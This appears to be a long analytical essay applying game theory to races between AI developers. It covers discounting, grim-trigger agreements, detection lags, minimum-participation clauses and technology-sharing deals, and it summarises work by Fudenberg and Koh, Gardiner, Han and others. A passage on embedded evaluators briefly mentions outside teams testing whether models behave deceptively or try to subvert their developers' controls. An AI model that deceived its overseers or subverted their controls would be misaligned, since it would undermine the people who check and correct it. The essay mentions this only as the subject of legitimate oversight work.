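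Tan argues that if we postpone AGI, we lose only economic and welfare gains, and that these losses are "recoverable and finite". But he treats global ruin, the worst result of deploying AGI too early, as an unbounded loss. He concludes that it may be better to wait longer than the best estimate suggests.

Delay also causes permanent losses, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure cannot be brought back. And if ruin is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability justifies any delay, so nobody could deploy AGI without being certain it was safe. The argument for delay works better if ruin is treated as a finite loss. A cure that arrives two years late fails the people who die in those two years but still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, while human extinction would deprive all of them of it. How long a delay is worth accepting then depends on how much each month of waiting reduces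 the risk. That reduction may shrink as the easier safety problems are solved, so there should be a point at which more waiting does more harm than good.

### Costs passed to later generations

Counting losses to future generations strengthens the case for caution, but those generations have no way to ask for it. Gardiner (2006) explains in *A Perfect Moral Storm* why this problem is harder to fix than a dilemma between two people who are alive at the same time. He was writing about climate change, where the present generation gets cheap energy and later generations suffer most of the damage.

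In the simplest version of his argument, generations do not overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation can give up 1 to spare the next a loss of 3. If they all do, every generation after the first is better off by 2. But each generation does better still if it accepts the previous generation's sacrifice and makes none of its own.

Gardiner argues that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. The first generation gains nothing, so it has no selfish reason to begin, and if it doesn't, the second generation is in the same position. Two prisoners could also set up a penalty for confessing, or one could return the other's favour later. Because its predecessors are dead, a generation that suffers from their choices can't punish them or return a favour.

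The argument applies only partly to AI. A catastrophe next year would hurt the developers and their families, so they have selfish reasons to prevent it. The argument fits slower harms better, such as a gradual loss of human control.

Gardiner also concludes that a successful agreement to cut emissions is no evidence that the countries in it care about the future. Countries that consider only their present citizens may well agree to cuts, but probably much smaller ones than if they also considered future citizens.

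Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, applies this point to the stag hunt. His critics Smead and Sandler had suggested that countries are stuck with the smaller catch on climate change. Gardiner replies that if governments care mainly about people alive today, their weak climate agreements may already be the stag, the outcome they most prefer. Similarly, trust might get AI developers the outcome they all prefer, but later generations might want something quite different.

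One reply to Gardiner is that generations overlap and people care about their descendants. He answers that overlap complicates the problem without solving it. Parents can bargain with their grown-up children, but neither can bargain with people who will live in two hundred years. Concern also tends to fade with distance. Someone who cares half as much about each generation as about the one before it would give a harm five generations away about 3% of its full weight, which could still matter if the harm were very large.

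Another reply is that some institutions outlive their members. A state that looked after its citizens indefinitely would count future citizens' losses, and economists often assume that states behave this way. Gardiner, in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, argues that this assumption fails a "laugh test" because many governments face an election every three to five years. A company can also last for generations, but it counts only its own losses and heavily discounts distant ones.

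Generations that never meet could still trade through assets and debts. A government could borrow the 8.28 that the developers want for stopping, and later taxpayers would repay it in return for a safer world. Nobody alive today would have to sacrifice anything. Markets for land and shares could have a similar effect. Owners hope to sell to younger people, so if buyers expect a dangerous future, prices fall now and owners have a selfish reason to prevent the danger.

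These trades show that protecting the future does not always require generosity. But later taxpayers cannot refuse the deal, and a government could just as easily borrow to speed up AI, leaving them with the debt and the added risk. Asset prices reflect only the dangers that buyers foresee and that would reduce what the assets earn. A loss of political freedom, for example, might not lower the price of land.

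### How much would developers have to care?

The people who run AI companies may count other people's losses simply because they care about them. In the example, each developer gives up 4.14 by stopping instead of restraining, and stopping spares non-parties 190, so a developer would agree to stop if it gave their losses only 2.2% of the weight it gives its own. Developers in the earlier assurance game gave them slightly more weight, since each counted a catastrophe as an extra loss of 250, which is 2.5% of 10,000.

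Concern for non-parties could motivate an agreement even when self-interest does not. If a catastrophe leaves the developers' profits untouched, each gives up 5 by moving from a race to mutual restraint, and the move spares non-parties losses of 1,800. Both developers would then want an agreement if each weighted non-parties' losses at 0.3% of its own.

These weights are low because the precautions are cheap compared with the harm they prevent. Suppose the developers could next lower the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% by accepting a profit of 37 each. This would cost them about 6 together and reduce non-parties' expected losses by 9, so it is still worth doing. But each developer would agree only if it gave non-parties' losses a weight of at least 33%. Developers with only mild concern for non-parties will therefore take the cheapest precautions but skip others that would still be worthwhile for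 society as a whole.

It is hard to tell whether any company gives outsiders even 2% weight. Public statements of concern are easy to make, and experiments in which people can protect outsiders at their own expense are better evidence of how much weight people give them. Many employees do seem worried, since 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but a company doesn't automatically act on its employees' concerns. Gardiner thinks a similar gap between concern and action is the most important cause of weak climate policy. He is optimistic that people care about future generations, or could come to, but argues that markets and governments have no good way to turn that concern into decisions. A company that sets its pace by revenue and its rivals' release dates could have the same problem.

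Advocates of caution could instead try to convince developers that caution is good for business. Gardiner supports such "win-win" arguments on climate change, where falling prices for renewable energy have made them more plausible. But he notes that they no longer work once the selfish choice differs from the right one. The developers in the example reach that point at a 2% risk. Beyond that point, they will take more care only if they care about other people's losses or someone makes them pay for those losses, for example through liability or insurance.

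Concern for others can also make a developer want to go faster. Tan considers a developer who believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. If it counts only its own loss of 300, the lower risk makes going first worth an extra 30. If it also fully counts the 10,000 that others would lose, going first is worth an extra 1,030. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman. An agreement that everyone kept would remove the need to win a race for the public's sake. But developers who each believe they are the safest may struggle to agree on terms, because none would want a slowdown that let a rival it considers less safe catch up.

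## When does an agreement hold with nobody to enforce it?

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" of that kind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. With no court or regulator to enforce an agreement, a developer that breaks it mainly risks losing its rivals' restraint in later years.

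### The same choice every year

In the earlier example, A gains 21.9 by racing while B restrains, so a promise between them fails if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every year, with no known final year, and agree that if either races, both will race from then on. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

Suppose also that a catastrophe wipes out profits only in the year it happens. If A keeps the agreement, it expects 44.1 every year. If A defects, it expects 66 this year and 40 in every later year. Defecting gains A 21.9 this year and loses it 4.1 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth 4.1 × δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the gain if δ is above 21.9/26, or about 0.84. A keeps the agreement if δ is 0.9, because the losses are then worth 36.9, but defects if δ is 0.8, because they are then worth only 16.4.

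The threshold is lower if a catastrophe ends both developers' profits for good. Let V be the value to A of an agreement that both keep. A collects 45 and continues to next year only if no catastrophe happens this year, so V = 0.98 × (45 + δV), which gives V = 44.1/(1 − 0.98δ). By the same reasoning, racing forever is worth 40/(1 − 0.8δ). If A defects, it gets 0.88 × (75 + δ × the value of racing forever).

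| Discount factor | Keep the agreement | Defect, then race forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5 | 95.3 |
| 0.6 | 107.0 | 106.6 |
| 0.9 | 373.7 | 179.1 |

A is indifferent at a discount factor of about 0.60. It needs less patience than before because racing now endangers all its later earnings as well as this year's profit.

At 0.9, A would keep the agreement even if B forgave a breach immediately, because defecting for one year and then returning to restraint would be worth 362, less than the 373.7 from keeping it. But if A expects B to race forever, A does best by racing too. So although the developers face a prisoner's dilemma in any single year, their choice over many years is close to an assurance game.

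These thresholds assume that B takes a year to discover the breach. When a catastrophe costs only one year's profit, the required annual discount factor falls from 0.84 to 0.50 if B takes three months, and rises to 0.92 if B takes two years. An investor who wants a 19% annual return has a discount factor of about 0.84, so a developer whose backers want a higher return would break the agreement unless its rivals could discover the breach in less than a year.

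### Keeping level with safety

The yearly example has only two speeds, and the faster one is always dangerous. In the model Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, the danger begins only when capability gets ahead of safety.

Each of the two firms can choose any speed between 0 and 1, and the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g < 1. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both face a hazard λ. Each additional unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each additional unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β.

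If the hazard stays constant above the threshold, the first cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). The firms race if λ is below this cutoff.

A second cutoff applies when a leading firm expects its rival to race regardless. By slowing to speed g, the leader removes the danger until the rival catches up, but gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth. The rival's effect on the leader's profits does not affect the comparison, since the rival races either way. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down, even without the rival's cooperation.

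With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

If the hazard is 0.75, for example, a firm gains by pacing when its rival will do the same, because it gives up 0.5 in growth to remove the hazard. A leader whose rival will race anyway also races, because pacing would give up 1.0 in growth and remove the hazard only for a while. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and either expectation can turn out to be correct.

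Trust therefore matters most in this middle range, where even a small loss can deter a firm from slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, a firm with a small lead races from the start because slowing down until a racing rival catches up would earn it about 1.5% less.

The firms in this model see each other's progress and can respond at once, so a defector gains almost nothing before its rival reacts. If each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, racing forever once the other defects, permanent pacing can hold whenever both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together.

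Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, because the firms give up less growth by keeping capability level with safety. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows as capability moves further beyond safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

The timing of an agreement also matters, because once capability has overtaken safety, the firms must pause until safety catches up and face the hazard while they wait. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two tied firms would wait at most 0.12 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, and at most 0.04 at a hazard of 0.6. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, the firms keep racing.

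The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If it is ten years, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, the two hazards are 9% and 6% a year, and the longest acceptable pauses are about 15 months and four and a half months. Developers who delay an agreement until their AI capabilities are far ahead of safety may therefore find that a pause is no longer in their interest.

### How much trust is enough?

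*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, measures trust directly. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and only further development creates danger. A firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay, and it suspects the rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop.

With the values in the main example and an average delay of two units of time, the formulas give two thresholds for how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below about 9%, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together or race forever, but neither will stop first. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as each grows more confident that the other is rational. If each puts that chance at 50%, the probability that they race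 forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is ten times the discount rate. A firm that keeps racing has little future to lose, so even a small chance of cooperation makes restraint worth the risk. With a lower hazard, firms would need more trust in each other to hold back.

### How long can a defection stay hidden?

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not discover a breach until months after it began. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a detection lag, L. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, both race, but the defector keeps its lead.

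With the earlier parameters and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 per unit of current profit, racing together is worth 1/(2 + λ), and racing against a rival that never finds out is worth 1/(1.5 + λ). A defection that stays hidden for L units of time is worth a weighted average of the two racing values. The weight on racing together is e^(−(1.5 + λ)L), which shrinks as L grows.

At a hazard of 0.6, racing together is worth 0.385 and undetected racing is worth 0.476. Their weighted average stays at or below 0.4 only if racing together has a weight of at least 0.832, so the longest lag at which pacing holds is −ln(0.832)/2.1, or about 0.09. At a hazard of 0.9, the minimum weight falls to 0.232 and the longest lag rises to about 0.61.

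| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race undetected forever | Longest lag pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

If a unit of time is ten years, the agreement can survive a detection lag of up to about ten and a half months at a hazard of 0.6 and about six years at 0.9. If profits, discounting and danger all move ten times as fast, these limits fall to 32 days and seven months. The agreement survives a longer lag when the danger to the firms is greater, because a defector gains less in secret and loses more once both firms race. Good monitoring is therefore most valuable when the danger is barely large enough for the firms to want an agreement.

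If the hazard is at least 1.0, pacing can hold however long the lag is. But in this version of the model, if there is any lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard level, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

The model treats a hidden system as harmless and unprofitable until the firm deploys it. Neither assumption fits current practice well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a system internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says that testing only the final version could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

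Hidden models can also speed up the research that produces their successors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A secret lead could then help a developer extend that lead, and pacing would hold only if the lag were shorter than the table gives.

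### What could an embedded evaluator reveal?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag by tracking internal progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. A one-time check like this can show how far ahead of its products a company is, but the company could speed up after the evaluators leave.

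Anthropic has since let evaluators stay longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also explained that the company uses outsiders instead of publishing everything because some facts, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Those facts would also best show whether a developer was training faster than it had promised, and an evaluator could check them without passing them to rivals.

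The value of outside evaluation depends on what evaluators can see and publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. These terms give METR some independence, although the companies still choose their evaluators.

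OpenAI's arrangements have a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in November. The assessors' main task is to examine alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and the systems that monitor the models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data and successive versions of a model when an evaluation requires it.

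Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, comes closest to what a pacing agreement would need. But an evaluator who checks whether a model is deceptive may have no mandate to report that the company is training its successor too quickly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also argues that the evaluators have less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

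AI companies could follow their rivals' progress partly through published figures. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report how much AI speeds up their own research. Mowshowitz also welcomed OpenAI's release of data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. But a company that chooses and calculates its own figures could use them to hide a breach of the agreement.

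Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that doubts its rival may prefer to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before it stops too, and it loses less by waiting when news travels quickly. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. Rational firms can then agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait for the other, and both race forever. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low.

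Monitoring also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause between two countries in which monitoring has to deter a secret advance that would bring benefits later, and it calculates the cost of detecting one quickly. That cost covers only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors see valuable technology, which may worry developers most.

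### Promises with penalties

A grim trigger is a crude punishment because it ends the agreement for everyone. Developers could instead agree to penalise only the one that broke its word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model to compare such a penalty with penalising all unsafe development. Players in such a model tend to copy whichever strategies are earning the most, rather than work out the best one themselves, so successful strategies spread.

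In one model, developers race in pairs for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer gives up a small amount of payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but if it wins, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained. The prize goes to whoever finishes first, or to both if they tie.

When the prize is large, developers' behaviour depends on the probability of disaster. Above 78%, they choose safety anyway. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Between 33% and 78%, two safe developers would earn more, but unsafe behaviour spreads because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize.

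In Han and colleagues' model, each of two developers can offer to commit to safety before a race, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer. The model allows five strategies.

| Strategy | Before the race | During the race |
|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | Offers to commit | Safe if the other commits, and punishes a breach |
| Committed non-punisher | Offers to commit | Safe if the other commits, but never punishes |
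| Cheat | Offers to commit | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | Refuses | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | Refuses | Always safe |

Developers who keep their promises don't have to develop safely when a rival refuses to commit. They develop unsafely too, so the rival can't win easily by refusing.

A punishment slows the offender down, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. If the other developer carries out the punishment, it also loses speed, either slowing from 1 to 0.7 or stopping completely, depending on the example. If an outside institution imposes the penalty instead, the other developer loses no speed.

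When risk is low, developers who openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the dominant group is developers who commit to the agreement and punish those who break it. At higher risk, most developers act safely without any commitment. Developers who commit and then cheat can survive if punishing them does too much harm to the punisher.

When the risk is low and punishing takes little from the punisher, blanket penalties suppress risk-taking that would have made both developers better off. Under the commitment scheme, a developer can avoid the penalty by declining to promise. At intermediate risk, blanket penalties leave many developers unsafe if punishing takes a lot from the punisher. Commitments work better in this range because safe developers no longer let those who openly take risks exploit them. The results are similar when an institution imposes the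 penalties.

Actual developers may have no penalty strong enough to make an agreement hold. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) suggests reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. Neither seems likely to cut a leading AI company's speed by two-thirds. The paper also considers rewards, such as sharing staff and knowledge with safe developers, which can speed up safe development without discouraging useful risks. But developers would have to give that help to their competitors.

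The 2020 model also casts doubt on simple retaliation. Han and colleagues add a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it makes no difference here, probably because the unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and, once both move at the same speed, still finishes first and takes the prize.

In the yearly example, even a small chance of a permanent lead would break an agreement. Suppose a catastrophe costs one year's profit and the discount factor is 0.9, so that the grim trigger sustains the agreement. If a year of racing alone gives A more than about a 6% chance of a permanent lead, which would earn it 66 a year instead of 40, A defects. Repeated play can restrain developers only if they expect the contest to continue, and some may expect the first superintelligence to end it.

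### Danger that does nothing to hold the agreement together

The hazard in all these conditions includes only disasters that hurt the developers themselves. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, disasters arrive at a rate of 0.9, which seems high enough for pacing, but two-thirds of them ruin hospitals and households without hurting the firms. The firms would then respond to a hazard of only 0.3, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so they would race.

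The yearly example shows the same pattern. Non-parties would lose 10,000 from a catastrophe in every row of this table, but the agreement becomes harder to sustain as the developers' own losses shrink.

| Share of that year's profits a catastrophe destroys | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.98 |
| 50% | No discount factor is high enough |

Nothing in the table would change if the figure of 10,000 rose to a million. Better monitoring would not help in the last row either, because the developers would have no agreement they wanted to protect.

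Self-interest sometimes justifies more caution than the single-year figures suggested. If a catastrophe would end all future profits, two developers patient enough to have a discount factor above about 0.85 would earn more by stopping until their systems pass safety tests, the safest option in the example, than by merely restraining themselves. At 0.9, stopping is worth 396 to each and restraint 374.

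But cooperation can also make developers take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms, if patient enough, can sometimes both earn more by taking turns to push ahead of safety than by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's dangerous but profitable turn because its own will come later. Their cooperation would expose the public to a hazard that pacing would have avoided.

Han and colleagues also count only what the two developers gain and lose when they argue against blanket penalties. In their model, unsafe development is the better outcome at a 30% risk of disaster. With their payoffs, if each unsafe race carried a single 30% chance of a disaster that also hurt outsiders, an outside loss of about 13% of the prize would be enough to make safe development better. Regulation to prevent such a race would then be sensible.

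### Do the assumptions hold?

Most of these results describe two firms, but several companies build frontier models. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will stop, and their argument extends to any number of firms if every firm sees immediately when another stops. Imperfect monitoring is a bigger problem in a larger group, because each additional member is another possible source of false alarms.

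Suppose a mistaken accusation in the yearly example makes developers race permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a catastrophe that costs one year's profit, the agreement holds if the chance of a false alarm is below about 6% a year. If monitors wrongly accuse each developer 2% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% with two developers, so the agreement holds. With four developers it is about 8%, which is too high even if their payoffs were otherwise the same. Developers that stay out of the agreement would make it even harder to sustain.

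The safety threshold is a bigger problem. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where it is, but real developers can only estimate it. If A believes its systems are still safe and B believes A has passed the threshold, B will think A has broken the agreement. Escape clauses in company policies make such disputes more likely. A rule about something measurable, such as the computing power used for training, would be easier to check, although it might not match the danger closely.

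In the model, the threshold also rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, but real developers can raise that speed by paying for more safety research. OpenAI reports that the working time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. If such work succeeds, it lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier to sustain. But a developer that shares its results pays for research that also benefits its rivals, so it has a reason to do too little.

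Stopping may not remove the danger either. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the risk from existing technology continues after development ends. A firm then weighs the profit from another step forward against the permanent increase in risk. Suppose its discount rate is 10% a year and the step adds one percentage point to its yearly risk of ruin. If it faces no risk yet, it takes the step only if profits rise by more than 10%. If it already faces a risk of 10% a year, the threshold falls to 5%. A firm that is more likely to be ruined anyway has less to protect, so a high level of danger can prolong the race.

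Finally, the developers must believe that their rivals would carry out the punishment. After a breach, A and B would each earn 44.1 a year by returning to restraint and 40 by racing, so both would be tempted to forgive. If A expects this, the threat won't deter it from defecting. A shorter punishment is easier to believe, but it can't be very short when a catastrophe costs only one year's profit. At a discount factor of 0.9, both would have to race for nine years to cancel out what A gained by defecting.

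Non-parties would bear most of the harm from that punishment. Nine years of racing carry an 87% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 17% for nine years of restraint. The public has no say in whether the developers adopt such a threat or carry it out after a false alarm.

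## What happens when some developers do not join?

A developer that refuses to join an agreement still benefits from the caution of those that do, without having to slow down. If enough developers refuse for this reason, too few will sign to reduce the danger much.

### How many would sign?

Suppose ten developers can each contribute one unit of restraint, such as a month's delay. Each unit takes 2.5 from the developer that contributes it and gives each of the ten, including that developer, a benefit of 1 by lowering the risk of a shared catastrophe. A developer acting alone would lose 2.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing.

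Developers that sign an agreement do whatever is best for the signatories together. Two signatories would together gain only 2 from each unit of restraint, less than the 2.5 needed to make it worthwhile, so they don't restrain themselves either. Three signatories would gain 3, so all three restrain themselves.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each non-signatory gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
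| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

Three is the only size at which the agreement achieves something and no developer would gain by joining or leaving. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would get nothing. If a fourth developer joined, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. An agreement among all ten would be worth 75 in total, but each developer could then raise its own payoff from 7.5 to 9 by leaving.

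Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), a study of cartels, calls these two conditions internal and external stability. The cartel in its model raises the price by producing less, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price and so always earn more than members. A member may still stay, because its departure would lower the price for everyone.

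They prove that some stable cartel exists in any industry with a finite number of firms, but it may be small. In their example, the only stable cartel in an industry of four or more firms has three members. With ten firms, their assumptions imply that each member earns about 2.3% more than under full competition and each outsider 4.7% more. If all ten joined, each would earn 33% more. Unlike a cartel's customers, who benefit when the cartel is weak, non-parties are worse off when an agreement on restraint is weak.

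*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one model, countries decide whether to sign. In another, they face the same choice indefinitely and can threaten only punishments they would not later agree to cancel. In both models, treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. These results can also apply to companies, because most such models treat each country as a single actor pursuing its own interest (Burger and Kolstad, 2008).

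Voluntary agreements have an advantage in AI because few companies build frontier models. In the example, the stable group has three members regardless of the number of developers. It achieves 3% of the possible gain with a hundred developers, 30% with ten and 75% with four.

The theory also predicts that fewer developers will sign when restraint is worth more. If each unit gave every developer 2 instead of 1, two signatories would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and a third would rather stay out. But Burger and Kolstad found the opposite in a laboratory experiment, where coalitions were larger when the shared benefit was higher. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports another experiment, which supports the theory's prediction of low participation. Few players joined a coalition that required members to do what was best for the whole group.

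This calculation does not take non-parties into account. If each unit of restraint also prevented a loss of 50 to non-parties, three developers would still sign, and non-parties would avoid losses of 150 instead of the 500 they would avoid if all ten developers signed.

### Staying away from the bargain

Dixit and Olson argued in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997) that earlier accounts of the theorem overlooked people's freedom not to take part in voluntary bargaining. So in their model, each person first decides alone whether to participate, and then those who do strike the best bargain they can among themselves.

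Suppose the ten developers could pay for a single safety test that costs 2.5 and is worth 1 to each of them. Any three could split the cost and still gain. If exactly three attend the negotiations, each pays about 0.83 and all ten developers benefit, which is efficient. But each developer would rather be one of the seven that pay nothing, and nothing determines which three should attend.

If the developers can't coordinate, each might attend with the same probability. Each is then indifferent between attending and staying away when that probability is about 9%, and three or more attend only about 6% of the time. Outcomes in Dixit and Olson's own model likewise range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

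They also find that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome. Each of the three developers that pay for the test gains only about 0.17. If attending cost each of them 0.2, none would come, even though the test would have left the ten developers 7.5 better off in total.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* tested this two-stage game in an experiment. Players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency, but an agreement that relied on it would not be voluntary.

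### Agreements that start once enough developers have signed

Hassabis said he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. A contract could include that condition as a minimum-participation clause, under which no developer has to pause until a given number have signed.

In the first example, a threshold of ten would solve the problem if everyone believed it would be enforced. A developer that refused to sign would get nothing, because the agreement would never start, but it would get 7.5 if it signed. All ten would therefore sign.

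Developers may not believe that the agreement depends on all ten signing. Once nine have signed, they can get 6.5 each by going ahead without the tenth. If the tenth expects them to do so, it stays out and gets 9.

Requiring every developer to join also gives each one a veto. A developer that cares little about the danger, or that needs a fast launch to survive, could block the agreement or demand a large payment for signing. If only eight of the ten had to sign, the agreement could take effect despite two refusals, but each developer would then want to be one of the two that stay out.

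The agreement also has to lapse if a signatory later leaves, since otherwise a developer could sign to meet the threshold and then withdraw. But this rule makes the agreement as vulnerable to false alarms as a grim trigger.

A high threshold is risky for non-parties. They benefit from ten units of restraint if all ten developers sign, but from none if only nine sign and those nine stick to the condition. If the alternative is a stable group of three, a threshold of ten is better for non-parties on average only if the chance that all ten sign is above 30%.

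### One developer slowing down alone

Gan estimates how much one of the three racing developers in the earlier scenario could reduce the risk by slowing down without any agreement. In the most drastic case, that developer cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule. Its rivals then cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

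| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one restrains | Risk if all three restrain | Share of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of this improvement comes from the restrained developer itself. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to 61% even if its rivals kept racing at 50%, because the restrained developer would add almost nothing to the total hazard. The rivals' response accounts for the remaining four percentage points.

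When one developer slows down, its rivals may either speed up or slow down too. Each rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. As its chance rises from a third towards a half, a small lead changes its odds more, which gives it a reason to speed up. But it also has a reason to slow down, because it expects to earn more and would therefore lose more in a catastrophe.

Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio of the prize to what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With N evenly matched developers, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. The cutoff is 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five. The ratio in Gan's scenario is exactly 3, so a small cut by one of three developers leaves the others' speed unchanged. With five developers and the same ratio, the others would speed up.

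Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was probably closer to a small cut than a near-stop. Gan's model gives little reason to expect the delay to slow Anthropic's rivals, although it could reduce the danger from Anthropic's own systems.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A developer that is behind may have the most to lose by agreeing to slow down, since the agreement could make its position permanent. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests that the leader could offer the lagging developer technology in return. The paper models two countries, but companies could face similar incentives.

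In each period of the model, either side can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that hurts both sides. Enough discoveries lead to "transformative AI", which benefits whoever reaches it first and harms the other. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, they race. The leader is certain to win under the deal and faces fewer accidents, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research.

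In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard that is one discovery behind has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead is so likely to win anyway that it would rather stop sharing.

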